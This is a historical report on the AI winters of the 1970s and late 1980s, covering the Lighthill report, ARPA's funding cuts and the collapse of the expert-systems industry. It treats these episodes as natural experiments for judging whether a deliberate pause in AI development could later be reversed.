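# AI winters as natural experiments in how halted AI research resumes

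## AI winters, natural experiments and the question of a pause

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research, and public confidence in it, fall sharply. Most histories count two. In the 1970s the Science Research Council, the main British funder of university science, cut its support for AI. ARPA (later DARPA), the US defence agency that had paid for most early American work, also cut its support. A second slump began in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems (programs that imitate human specialists) collapsed. Research continued through both slumps, and since about 2012 the field has grown well past its earlier peaks.

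Interest in these episodes has revived because some people now want a deliberate pause, in which governments or developers halt some class of AI development, usually because of its dangers. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls an outright pause infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible.

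Whether AI development could restart after a halt matters to the dispute over a pause. A reversible halt lets people resume development if the dangers turn out smaller than they feared or if they learn to control them. An irreversible halt needs much stronger grounds because it would also give up whatever later AI would have brought.

### Easily, slowly, in a burst or not at all

Writers disagree about what would follow a pause. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk of a very long stop low. Grace argues that later generations are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and that it is odd to assume today's society is so much more capable of acting than its successors.

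In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, also on the web forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) comes to nearly the opposite view. Wolajacy argues that two forces drive AI: the long-run improvement in computing known as Moore's law, and a rapid rise in investment, which depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment. On this view, a pause would break the momentum and so "probably" amount to an AI winter, leaving only the slower gains from Moore's law.

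Others expect a burst because of overhang, the unused potential, such as cheaper computing, that builds up during a halt and that developers can use at once when it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the speed of research at a given level of AI capability as proportional to (xK)^ε, where K is a laboratory's total computing power, x is the share used to make AI more capable, and ε measures how strongly research responds to computing. In the model, K doubles every six months, so a laboratory that stops for a year returns with four times as much. It can then retrace its original path, one year late, using an eighth of its computing power where it once needed half. Gan would put the spare capacity into safety research. If the laboratory instead went back to using half, and ε were one half, a value Gan uses to illustrate the formula, it would progress from the point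 where it stopped twice as fast as it would have without the pause.

In Gan's argument, K grows whatever happens to the research, but wolajacy expects investors to leave during a pause, and much of the growth in computing power would then presumably stop too. Better algorithms can still raise effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, even if nobody buys a new machine during the halt. Past slumps provide some evidence on what happens to funding and hardware while research is out of favour. They are less informative about Grace's point, which concerns what people in the future will want.

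### Two ways of building AI

Symbolic AI, dominant from the 1960s to the 1980s, uses explicit rules and symbols that people write. Its founders believed a computer could reason by applying logic to a large enough store of facts. The best-known demonstration, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1971), answered typed questions about toy blocks on a simulated table. Winograd later said the famous dialogue was carefully scripted and the program never worked reliably, even in its tiny world.

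Expert systems were the commercial form of symbolic AI. Each applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules drawn from specialists. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes how they were built. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, drafted rules from the answers and loaded them into a general reasoning program. The engineer then ran test cases, traced the chain of rules behind each mistake and went back to the specialist for a correction. One early system, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections. Some buyers ran expert systems on Lisp machines, costly workstations designed for Lisp, the main American AI programming language.

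A neural network is a program of many connected numerical units. It learns the strengths of the connections from data instead of following rules that someone wrote. The pioneering example was the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built at Cornell University with US Navy funding. Its 400 light sensors fed about 1,000 artificial neurons, and the machine produced a single output.

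Researchers in symbolic AI controlled the mainstream of the field for decades. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, one of the two leading texts of its time, dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences, on the ground that no attempt had succeeded. Funding went largely to symbolic AI in the early 1980s but largely to neural networks in the 2010s, so the second revival only partly resumed the work that had stopped.

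### From Dartmouth to ImageNet

The field dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, for which John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence". Government money followed, most of it military in the United States, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. American funding for machine translation had already dried up after a scientific panel issued a damning report in 1966. In 1973 the Lighthill report attacked AI research in Britain, and Congress barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. Expert systems brought money back in the early 1980s. Japan's Fifth Generation computing project alarmed other governments, and Britain, Europe and the United States responded with their own programmes, including DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983,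 but the boom was over by the end of the decade. Neural networks found a few uses in the meantime, including a system from AT&T Bell Laboratories that American banks adopted for processing cheques. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet, a neural network that the Toronto doctoral student Alex Krizhevsky had written to run on video-game graphics chips, had an error rate of 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up.

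### The "Dark Ages" panel of 1984

The phrase "AI winter" goes back to the middle of the expert-systems boom. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened the panel by describing "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years. He then sketched a worst case for the next five years. The Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its autonomous vehicles failed to roll, the Japanese project would go nowhere, every startup would fail, and the large companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, and everybody would hurriedly rename their research projects.

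McDermott said some people were calling this condition the "AI Winter", after nuclear winter, the global cooling that some scientists expected from the soot of a nuclear war. Someone had asked him whether "nuclear winter" meant cutting off funding for nuclear weapons. Popular accounts often credit the warning to Minsky and Roger Schank, McDermott's colleague at Yale. The scenario was McDermott's, though. Schank was on the panel and did expect trouble, but Minsky was not on it.

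McDermott thought neither the worst case nor a milder version of it was likely. The panel disagreed about how disappointment would lead to a loss of funding. Schank thought the danger came from large companies that were staffing new AI groups with people who barely knew the subject. When those groups failed to deliver, he expected company presidents to complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and research budgets to suffer. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (a different McDermott) doubted this. He expected customers who had hoped for too much to become better informed, and support to continue as long as a fair fraction of systems proved useful. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University foresaw an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble, and pointed to biotechnology, where many companies had returned to solid research after a period of wild claims.

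Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, was the most confident. He thought government funding was hard to start but tended to continue once started. A member of the audience pointed out that DARPA had funded research on understanding continuous speech from 1970 to 1975, had cut back severely when the work seemed to have failed, and was now funding it again. Ohlander put the chances of the same thing happening again at "nil". Yet DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and Haigh judges that by the end of the decade the field was in the winter McDermott had described. People close to the funding had badly misjudged how long it would last, which is a reason to be cautious about any confident forecast of funding after a pause.

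### What a natural experiment requires

Nobody can run a controlled trial that shuts half the world's AI laboratories for ten years. The usual substitute is a natural experiment, in which an event outside researchers' control changes one factor and lets them estimate its effect by comparison. This requires an external shock, a comparison group that the shock did not affect, and an outcome measured in both groups.

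The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) describes a simple example. In the early 1990s New Jersey raised its minimum hourly wage from $4.25 to $5.05, and the economists David Card and Alan Krueger wanted to know whether the rise reduced employment. They could not tell from New Jersey alone, because employment changes for many reasons. So they compared fast-food restaurants there with ones across the border in eastern Pennsylvania, where the labour market was similar but the minimum wage had not risen. They found that the increase had no effect on the number of employees.

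AI winters meet these conditions only in part. The weakest point is the shock, because funders often cut AI after disappointing results, so slow progress may have caused the cuts as well as resulted from them. Congress's restriction on ARPA comes closer to an outside shock, because it arose from Vietnam-era worries about military influence over universities and had little to do with the quality of AI research. Comparison groups exist both within computer science, where other branches drew on many of the same funders, and across countries. Haigh notes that AI publications and funding rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while the American field was shrinking.

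Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, who shared the 2021 economics prize with Card, showed that a natural experiment reveals an effect only among those whose behaviour it changed. ARPA's cuts can therefore show what happened to laboratories that depended on ARPA money, but not directly what would happen if every laboratory stopped at once.

Studies of other sciences have had cleaner natural experiments. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) uses two shocks to German research: the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists, and Allied bombing in the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of the scientists lowered research output by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the usual spread between cases), and that drop persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of the physical facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded. Both shocks were far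 more violent than a cut in grants, but the contrast is a good reason to count people separately from money and equipment.

### Money, people, knowledge, outside progress and recovery time

Five quantities describe a halt and what follows it. The first is money, including who withdrew it, from which laboratories, and who restored it. The second is people. Researchers who move to a company or a neighbouring field may be able to return, but people who never enter the field cannot. The third is codified knowledge, which is recorded in papers, textbooks, programs or programming languages. The fourth is tacit knowledge, which passes mainly through working beside people who have it and is more likely to be lost when a group breaks up. The fifth is outside progress, which covers whatever improves elsewhere during the slump, such as the graphics chips that AlexNet later used, and is the source of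 any overhang.

The last is recovery time, the number of years until a stated measure regains its earlier peak. The choice of measure can change the answer completely. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that there was no general slump in the 1970s, because membership of the main American special interest group for AI almost tripled between 1973 and mid-1978. For the later slump, Haigh counts references to "artificial intelligence" in a large collection of English texts. By 2010 they had fallen to less than a third of their peak and were still falling. On that measure, the field had not begun to recover more than twenty years after the bust. But the count misses much of the work on neural networks, which had continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", as McDermott's remark about renamed projects would suggest.

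## The cuts of the 1970s: the Lighthill report and ARPA

The British cuts of the 1970s grew out of trouble in a single university department. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker, had come to believe that people could build machines that think and learn, according to the University of Edinburgh's history of the subject. He started a small group there in 1963, and three years later the university formed a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. According to Williams, in *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*, a large SRC grant paid for the department, and Michie held it jointly with Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to the question of how the brain stores information, and Richard Gregory, a psychologist, who had both left Cambridge to join. Longuet-Higgins and Gregory wanted to use computers to study the mind, while Michie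 wanted to build intelligent machines.

The partnership soon went wrong. According to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, Gregory left in 1970 to set up a laboratory in Bristol with money from the Medical Research Council. Gregory had chaired the department and handled much of its routine business, and those who stayed disagreed over who should take this over. They also competed for access to computers. These tensions became bad enough that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department.

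Meanwhile the SRC was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its officials worried that the work was not delivering the promised results. The two main British centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted expensive American hardware. Edinburgh was pressing for a PDP-10, the machine that most AI researchers in the United States used. The SRC's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked an outsider, James Lighthill, to survey the field. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was known for his work on fluids. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers and finished the survey in July 1972. The SRC published it early the next year with replies from four scientists, so the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains both the attack on AI research and much of the defence.

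### How independent the report was

Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, drew on Lighthill's papers and concluded that the SRC steered this apparently independent report at the outset. Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, goes further, writing that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. But the council was divided. In 1972, a panel of computing specialists had reviewed the field for it and recommended special encouragement for the machine-oriented part of AI.

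Agar also finds a motive in Lighthill's career. Lighthill had long held that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, and basic AI was tied to few. Local resentment may have played a part too. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, thought that Edinburgh's AI groups had made enemies in departments with heavy teaching loads because the groups concentrated talent and publicity and were free from teaching.

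This history affects how far the British cut counts as an outside shock. Quarrels over administration and the price of an American computer had little to do with whether AI could work, so any British group outside Edinburgh that lost support did so partly for reasons unrelated to its own results. Edinburgh's troubles, however, helped bring about the report, and a department in that state might have declined even if it had kept its grants.

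### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters, assembling products or working out a chemical's structure from measurements. Category C used computers to study the central nervous system and included much of psychology. Category B lay between them, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill counted as a robot any device or program that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job, including a program that stacked simulated blocks.

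Lighthill thought automation belonged with computer science and control engineering, and brain research with biology and psychology. If those were the only two kinds of work, funders could treat them separately and would not need a field called AI. The case for a single field therefore depended on category B, which Lighthill thought people justified mainly by what it contributed to the other two categories.

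In categories A and C, Lighthill found some respectable achievements, though fewer than researchers had expected. Automation had to compete with conventional engineering, which had done well in the same years. British authorities had accepted that an automatic landing system built on classical control methods would fail less than once in ten million landings. By contrast, large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and machine translation had produced little of use. But he credited AI researchers with valuable programming languages, some of them used well beyond the field.

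Lighthill's main technical explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by search must try sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. If a puzzle has ten choices at each step, a computer that checks a million sequences a second can check every sequence of six steps in one second. Nine steps take about 17 minutes, twelve take more than 11 days, and fifteen take about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill therefore thought that faster machines would not solve this problem for general methods such as automatic theorem proving.

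Programs got round the problem by using heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which choices to ignore. If a heuristic leaves only two of the ten choices at each step, twelve steps give 4,096 sequences, which the same computer checks in about four thousandths of a second. Lighthill accepted that such programs worked, and praised Dendral, which inferred chemical structures from laboratory data. But the knowledge in them came from people. Chess programs played about as well as an English county club player, and Lighthill gave most of the credit to the humans who had written the rules for judging a position. SHRDLU, the blocks-world program, greatly impressed Lighthill, but it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a table top. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat attempts to extend the method to a much wider subject.

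Lighthill concluded that the attempt to build a bridge was failing. In the published text he made no costed recommendations, but predicted that continued failure in category B may lead to a loss of prestige and eventually of money. This is more guarded than many later accounts, including Haigh's, which say that he opposed funding for category B. Lighthill also removed all specific comments on British projects before publication, so the printed version does not show what the SRC heard about Michie's group.

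In his survey, Lighthill looked 25 years ahead and refused to base any research decision on speculation about what might happen after 2000. His pessimism about general-purpose systems held up fairly well over that period. The advances in learning systems that changed the field came after 2012, so a funder that followed his rule would have given them no weight.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, kept Lighthill's three letters but had B stand for "basic" research. The aim of category B was then to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not the result was useful or resembled a brain. Sutherland argued that most of the new concepts had come from this work. It also trained researchers, and he asked where the other two categories would get trained workers if the SRC stopped paying for basic AI.

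Sutherland defended the subject but judged British work in it harshly. He said that much of it was about seven years behind the three leading American laboratories, and that Britain had too few first-class people to make spending, say, £1 million at once worthwhile. He wanted the SRC to send young researchers to the United States, attract some Americans to Britain, buy a PDP-10 so that both groups could run American programs, and support a few able people generously for five to seven years. Michie rejected this assessment of British work and referred readers to a favourable one by Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI).

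Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill. He argued that several ideas AI researchers took credit for were older than they supposed, or had come from people working on machine translation, library catalogues and filing systems. He disliked the label "artificial intelligence" because it covered such a mixture of activities that no funder could have a sensible policy about it. He thought a ban would punish good work, while privileged funding would waste a lot of money.

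Bushell places Longuet-Higgins firmly on Lighthill's side. This is broadly right, since Longuet-Higgins believed that AI's main scientific value lay in what it could reveal about human thought, and his reply gave such work a new name, "cognitive science". But he also expressed sympathy for Sutherland's redefinition of category B and saw a place for research on general problems that recur across vision, language and reasoning. So even among the four people the SRC chose to reply, only Needham endorsed Lighthill's view of category B with little reservation.

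Michie first objected to Lighthill's procedure. Lighthill had listed about fifty people whose work or comments had helped, including McCarthy, Minsky and Nilsson. According to Michie, Lighthill listed these Americans only because he had read their publications, and he never asked their opinion, though the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. The list of outside contacts that Agar found in the archive fits this complaint, because everyone Agar names from it worked in Britain.

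Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. Aircraft engineers and students of bird flight share a science, aerodynamics, and a wind tunnel is equipment for testing its theories. Calling the building of wind tunnels the bridge between the two subjects would mistake the apparatus for the science. Michie argued that, in the same way, the true link between automation and brain research was a theory of intelligence, still at a primitive stage, and that researchers built robots to test it. Agar sees an irony here, because Michie had drawn a similar map of the field in a 1964 report on British computing. It was a dumb-bell with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a connecting bridge marked with a question mark. Lighthill's map was so similar that Agar thinks it must derive, directly or indirectly, from Michie's.

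In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, McCarthy made the most damaging criticism, that the three categories had no room for the subject AI researchers were trying to study. McCarthy held that how to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Researchers can therefore study problem solving for its own sake, using chess as a convenient test, much as geneticists use fruit flies.

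McCarthy also thought Lighthill had misunderstood the combinatorial explosion. AI researchers had known about it from the beginning and had developed heuristics to reduce it. The automatic landing system worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and somebody guaranteed a clear runway. Landing on an unmarked dirt strip with potholes and perhaps cows on it would need AI.

McCarthy also complained of researchers who made a computer do something new and published the fact without explaining how the program worked, and of inventors of general schemes who had promised results by particular dates and missed them. He rated the field "only moderately successful", with progress faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical ones. The two sides agreed more about the field's record than their tone suggests. They disagreed mainly about whether slow progress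 on a hard question was a reason to stop working on it.

### What Britain cut and what it kept

The argument continued in May 1973, when Nilsson and ten colleagues from SRI, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California wrote to Flowers. In June, Lighthill debated Michie, Gregory and McCarthy at the Royal Institution in London for BBC television. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain still dried up quickly. According to an introduction to the archived edition of Lighthill and colleagues, a massive loss of confidence in the academic establishment, including the SRC, lasted almost a decade, though AI research continued.

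Neither Bushell nor Haigh gives yearly grant totals, so their accounts show that British funding fell but not by how much. The accounts agree that the damage centred on category B, especially Michie's group, which lost money and was reorganised as a result of the report. In a letter of November 1982, which Agar cites, Lighthill claimed that the new structure had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", with the main work going on very satisfactorily while Michie moved to the sidelines. Lighthill had an obvious interest in saying so. A month earlier, Needham and a colleague, Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, had recommended a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the department still lacked some of what it needed. Still, AI at Edinburgh survived. The university divides its history of the subject into four periods of about ten years each, and the Lighthill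 report marks the end of the first.

Some British researchers depended little on SRC funding. Gregory had moved to Bristol on Medical Research Council money before Lighthill began his review. Longuet-Higgins, who left for Sussex in 1974, held a Royal Society research professorship from 1968 to 1988, so his salary did not depend on Edinburgh's grants. Both studied the brain and the mind, work that Lighthill had approved of and that funders outside computing supported. Michie had no such protection, because basic research on machine intelligence was of little interest to the Medical Research Council and too far from products to attract much industrial money.

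In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie called the result a "shotgun divorce" between researchers who studied the mind and those who built knowledge into machines. The phrase describes the British cut better than "halt" does, because each side carried on with its own work. But Lighthill had dismissed the basic research that joined them as unnecessary, and the SRC was now reluctant to fund it. Sutherland had wanted to bring basic AI closer to the study of the mind, and had suggested a single panel to fund it alongside formal linguistics and psychological research on cognition.

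### ARPA's money and the law of 1969

Lighthill believed that AI researchers with military sponsors were more sheltered. Where an agency such as ARPA paid for the work, he wrote, scientists tended to avoid disagreeing in public, in the hope of increasing total funding. He thought a poorer country like Britain could not afford that. By one report, ARPA spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, and Carnegie Mellon was also receiving substantial sums by the 1970s. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that ARPA chose well-connected groups without formal competition and did not require specific results from them.

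The arrangement left those groups vulnerable to a change in ARPA's rules. They needed large, costly computers, had few other sponsors, and had not yet produced anything with clear commercial potential. The National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of university science, gave few grants for computing research in those years.

Congress did change the rules. The Mansfield Amendment, part of the military authorisation act for the 1970 fiscal year, barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. It became law in November 1969, although Haigh dates the law to 1973. Congress loosened the wording a year later, but the pressure for military relevance remained, and in 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to the front of its name.

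Congress acted nearly two years before Flowers approached Lighthill, for reasons to do with Vietnam and the universities. This makes it less likely that the Lighthill report prompted American funders to ask harder questions, as a popular story claims. Haigh also doubts that one attack on a controversial British laboratory could have set off an international collapse. Lighthill may have given sceptics in Washington something to quote, but the main change in American policy was already under way.

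As the National Science Foundation took on more responsibility for basic research, DARPA asked for a firmer military justification and attached more conditions to its funding. In 1972 it stopped supporting Shakey, a wheeled robot at SRI that planned its own movements. In about 1975 it severely cut its speech programme, a decision that came up at the 1984 "Dark Ages" panel. Unlike the general demand for military relevance, the speech cut looks like an ordinary response to disappointing results, so any later slowdown in speech research may have had the same technical causes as the cut.

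### Whether there was a first AI winter

Haigh found no sign that the field shrank, as might be expected if funders in both countries had turned away from AI. The evidence comes mainly from SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and about 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership therefore grew by roughly 19 percent a year before the supposed winter and 23 percent a year during it.

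General growth in computing does not explain the rise, since total ACM membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART. The main international AI conference also drew nearly 1,000 people in 1977, and American researchers founded their own association in 1979. References to "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age, and then rose steadily from 1970 to 1980, according to a word count like the one Haigh made for the later slump.

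These figures are good evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but much weaker evidence about funded research. Anyone with a professional interest could join SIGART and read its newsletter, including students, programmers in industry and people from neighbouring fields. A laboratory could lose half its grant, cancel its robot and stop hiring without losing any SIGART members. SIGART was also part of an American society, so its membership is little evidence about Britain, where the deepest cut took place. The word counts include hostile references as well as friendly ones. Several books attacking AI appeared in these years, and every article about the Lighthill report would have raised the count.

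At least one measure of prestige did fall. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, were AI researchers. After Allen Newell and Herbert Simon shared the prize in 1975, no AI researcher won it again for 19 years, while nine people won it for theoretical computer science. Haigh warns that major awards lag years behind the research they honour, so the gap is weak evidence about any particular year. But it suggests that AI lost standing among computer scientists while its numbers were growing.

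Haigh explains the contrast by arguing that the history of the 1970s has come mostly from a few famous laboratories. The SIGART newsletter later described American AI as having three parts: a few highly visible sites with major efforts, many sites with fewer workers, and a scattering of people in other fields. ARPA's informal contracts had gone only to the highly visible sites. People from those sites gave the keynote talks and wrote the memoirs, and Haigh allows that they may well have suffered. If they did experience a winter, later writers were wrong to assume that everyone else had too.

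This report counts a period as an AI winter only if funding and confidence both fell sharply. Britain had one in basic research from 1973. The case for an American winter is weaker. Some of ARPA's laboratories lost money or freedom, but the number of people who wanted to work on AI kept rising, and they were spread over more places than before. The cuts therefore affected only some places and some kinds of work. Even in the worst years, a British researcher who had lost a grant could read new American papers and, with a suitable computer, run new American programs. Most AI research continued throughout, so the field did not have to be restarted from nothing.

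## The collapse of the expert-systems industry

In the 1970s AI researchers depended mainly on governments for funding. By the mid-1980s companies had begun to buy expert systems, so researchers also had customers and investors. The next slump started in this commercial market.

### Building and maintaining an expert system

An expert system kept its rules and facts in a knowledge base, and an inference engine applied them to each case. A rule for putting together computer orders might be that if an order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, the system adds a controller. In forward chaining, the engine looked for rules whose conditions matched the facts, carried them out and recorded the results as new facts, which could trigger further rules. An engine could also chain backward, starting from a possible conclusion, such as a particular infection, and checking whether the facts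 supported it.

Because the engine was separate from the rules, people could reuse it. Researchers at Stanford took the medical rules out of Mycin, the blood-infection program, and kept the rest as Emycin, a "shell" that others could fill with rules for their own subject. But most of the work was in writing the rules. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the standard history of DARPA's programme in these years, reports that Mycin's 475 rules took 20 person-years to produce, or about 24 rules per person-year. A shell did little to speed this up, because every new subject needed its own rules.

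Expert systems could not learn, so even after a system was finished, somebody had to rewrite its rules whenever products or working practices changed. The systems were also brittle, giving unreliable answers to cases at or beyond the edge of their rules. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of US government support for computing, cites McCarthy's 1990 complaint that a small change in knowledge or practice could make such a program obsolete or too narrow to use.

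The most widely publicised expert system was XCON, owned by the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and XCON translated each customer's requirements into a configuration that the factory could build. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, later one of the "Dark Ages" panellists, delivered the first version, which had 480 rules, in 1980. Haigh relates in Communications of the ACM that articles and textbooks credited XCON with cutting months from delivery times by removing a long process of review and testing. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, though Roland and Shiman attribute that sum to XCON alone. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems.

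Those 59 people were probably worth their wages. Even at $200,000 each per year, they would have cost DEC less than $12 million, under a third of the claimed savings. But DEC was unusual in being a computer company that performed the same complicated task for order after order. Buyers with less to save still needed scarce specialists, whose wages the boom had driven up. Haigh thinks the market failed mainly because companies that bought software to automate expertise then found they had to hire new experts to maintain it.

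### Start-ups, Lisp machines and corporate groups

*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) lists the new firms' three main products as Lisp machines, AI programming languages and expert-system software. The leading software firms were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist behind the chemistry program Dendral, set up Teknowledge with nineteen colleagues, who each put in a few thousand dollars. IntelliCorp began by selling access to a program that helped biologists plan gene-cloning experiments. When sales disappointed, it turned to a general-purpose shell, the Knowledge Engineering Environment, released in late 1983. Peter Hart, who co-founded another start-up that year, recalled that a new expert-systems company seemed to appear every week.

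Symbolics and Lisp Machine Inc., two companies that came out of MIT, built Lisp machines around custom processors. Texas Instruments and Xerox sold competing machines. Symbolics released its first product in 1981 and became the largest company in AI, with product revenue of $101.6 million in its 1986 fiscal year. Its more powerful models cost about $50,000.

Companies including IBM, DEC, General Electric and General Motors developed expert systems for their own use. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) compares this boom with the current one in large language models. Senator cites typical estimates of about $1 billion invested in 1985 alone. Companies offered salaries of $30,000 to lure students out of graduate school. Senator sees in articles of the time an assumption that AI scientists were scarce enough to choose among sponsors, and thinks this attitude probably put off some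 people who might later have funded research.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing in October 1983. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to fund computer research broadly and see what applications it made possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted specific products to offer Congress and the armed services. The plan combined the two approaches: DARPA would pay for better chips, faster computers and AI software, and use them in an autonomous land vehicle for the army, a "pilot's associate" to advise aircrew, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA proposed to spend $50 million in the first year, rising to $150 million a year, and about $600 million in total over the first phase. Roland and Shiman put the extra spending over the decade to 1993 at $1 billion.

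Much of the plan depended on expert systems. The land vehicle was supposed to drive 50 kilometres cross-country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, observe a target and report back. The planners estimated that this would take about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second. For later systems the planners aimed for 30,000 rules, which would have taken more than 1,200 person-years to write at the rate people had written Mycin's. Faster computers could run rules more quickly but did not help anyone write them. DARPA therefore paid Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to develop much more capable shells, hoping that one general tool would serve all three applications.

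In 1985 the programme spent $68.2 million instead of the planned $95 million, largely because the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence effort, had taken over some of the programme's chip research. In December 1985 Reagan signed a deficit-reduction law that forced spending cuts across the government. Because he exempted military personnel and missile defence, other defence programmes had to absorb their share of the cuts. Between January and July 1986 DARPA's computing offices lost 31 percent of their combined budget.

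In the table below, the Strategic Computing budgets come from Roland and Shiman and the other figures from the National Research Council. All are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Strategic Computing | DARPA basic AI research | DARPA applied AI research | All federal AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | – | 21.6 | 56 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 68.2 | 34.1 | 78 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 116 | 41 | 138 | 252 |
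| 1987 | 102.3 | 44 | 135.5 | 257 |
| 1988 | 132 | 36 | 151 | 274 |

On these figures, federal spending on AI was still growing in 1988, after the commercial market had collapsed, but the totals probably overstate AI research because they seem to include all of Strategic Computing. The federal total for 1986 includes $116 million for the programme, which was its entire budget that year. That budget also covered chips, parallel computers and $12 million that Congress had reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University. DARPA's spending on basic research is a better guide to AI itself, and it fell by 18 percent between 1987 and 1988.

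### Cheaper workstations and lost customers

The makers of Lisp machines suffered first. Symbolics's product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. It lost more than $25 million in fiscal 1987 on total sales of about $104 million. Texas Instruments's industrial automation and AI businesses also lost money in 1987. The trade publication Tech Monitor attributed this partly to the bankruptcy of a major contract-manufacturing customer, presumably Lisp Machine Inc.

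The Lisp-machine makers lost out to makers of general-purpose workstations, such as Sun and Apollo, which had far more customers and whose computers could run Lisp alongside other languages. *The Lisp Machine* (Withington, 1991), written at Symbolics, lists the usual reasons for dismissing the machines: the failure of so many vendors, the move towards standard equipment, and advances in processors that execute simple instructions very quickly. Withington thought reports of the Lisp machine's death were greatly exaggerated, but the general-purpose machines had won commercially. AI researchers could now do much of their work on cheaper computers, so the fall in Lisp-machine sales is a poor measure of how much research was going on.

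All four leading software start-ups lost money and cut staff in 1987–88. Tech Monitor reported that Teknowledge lost $6.7 million in one quarter, on sales that had fallen 31 percent to $3.8 million. Teknowledge laid off 60 of its 200 employees and closed its direct sales operation. The company blamed falling revenue from its expert-system tools, heavy spending on development and marketing, and growing price competition.

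Senator argues that selling shells was never a viable business. Customers wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their industry, because acquiring that knowledge was the main expense, and an empty shell left them to pay for it themselves. Even a good system often dealt with only a small part of a professional's job. Doctors, for example, gained little from automated diagnosis because they spent little of their time on diagnosis. In a large business such as an airline, where many people handle parts of one booking over several days, the shared database was the essential technology, and software that wasn't connected to it was of limited use.

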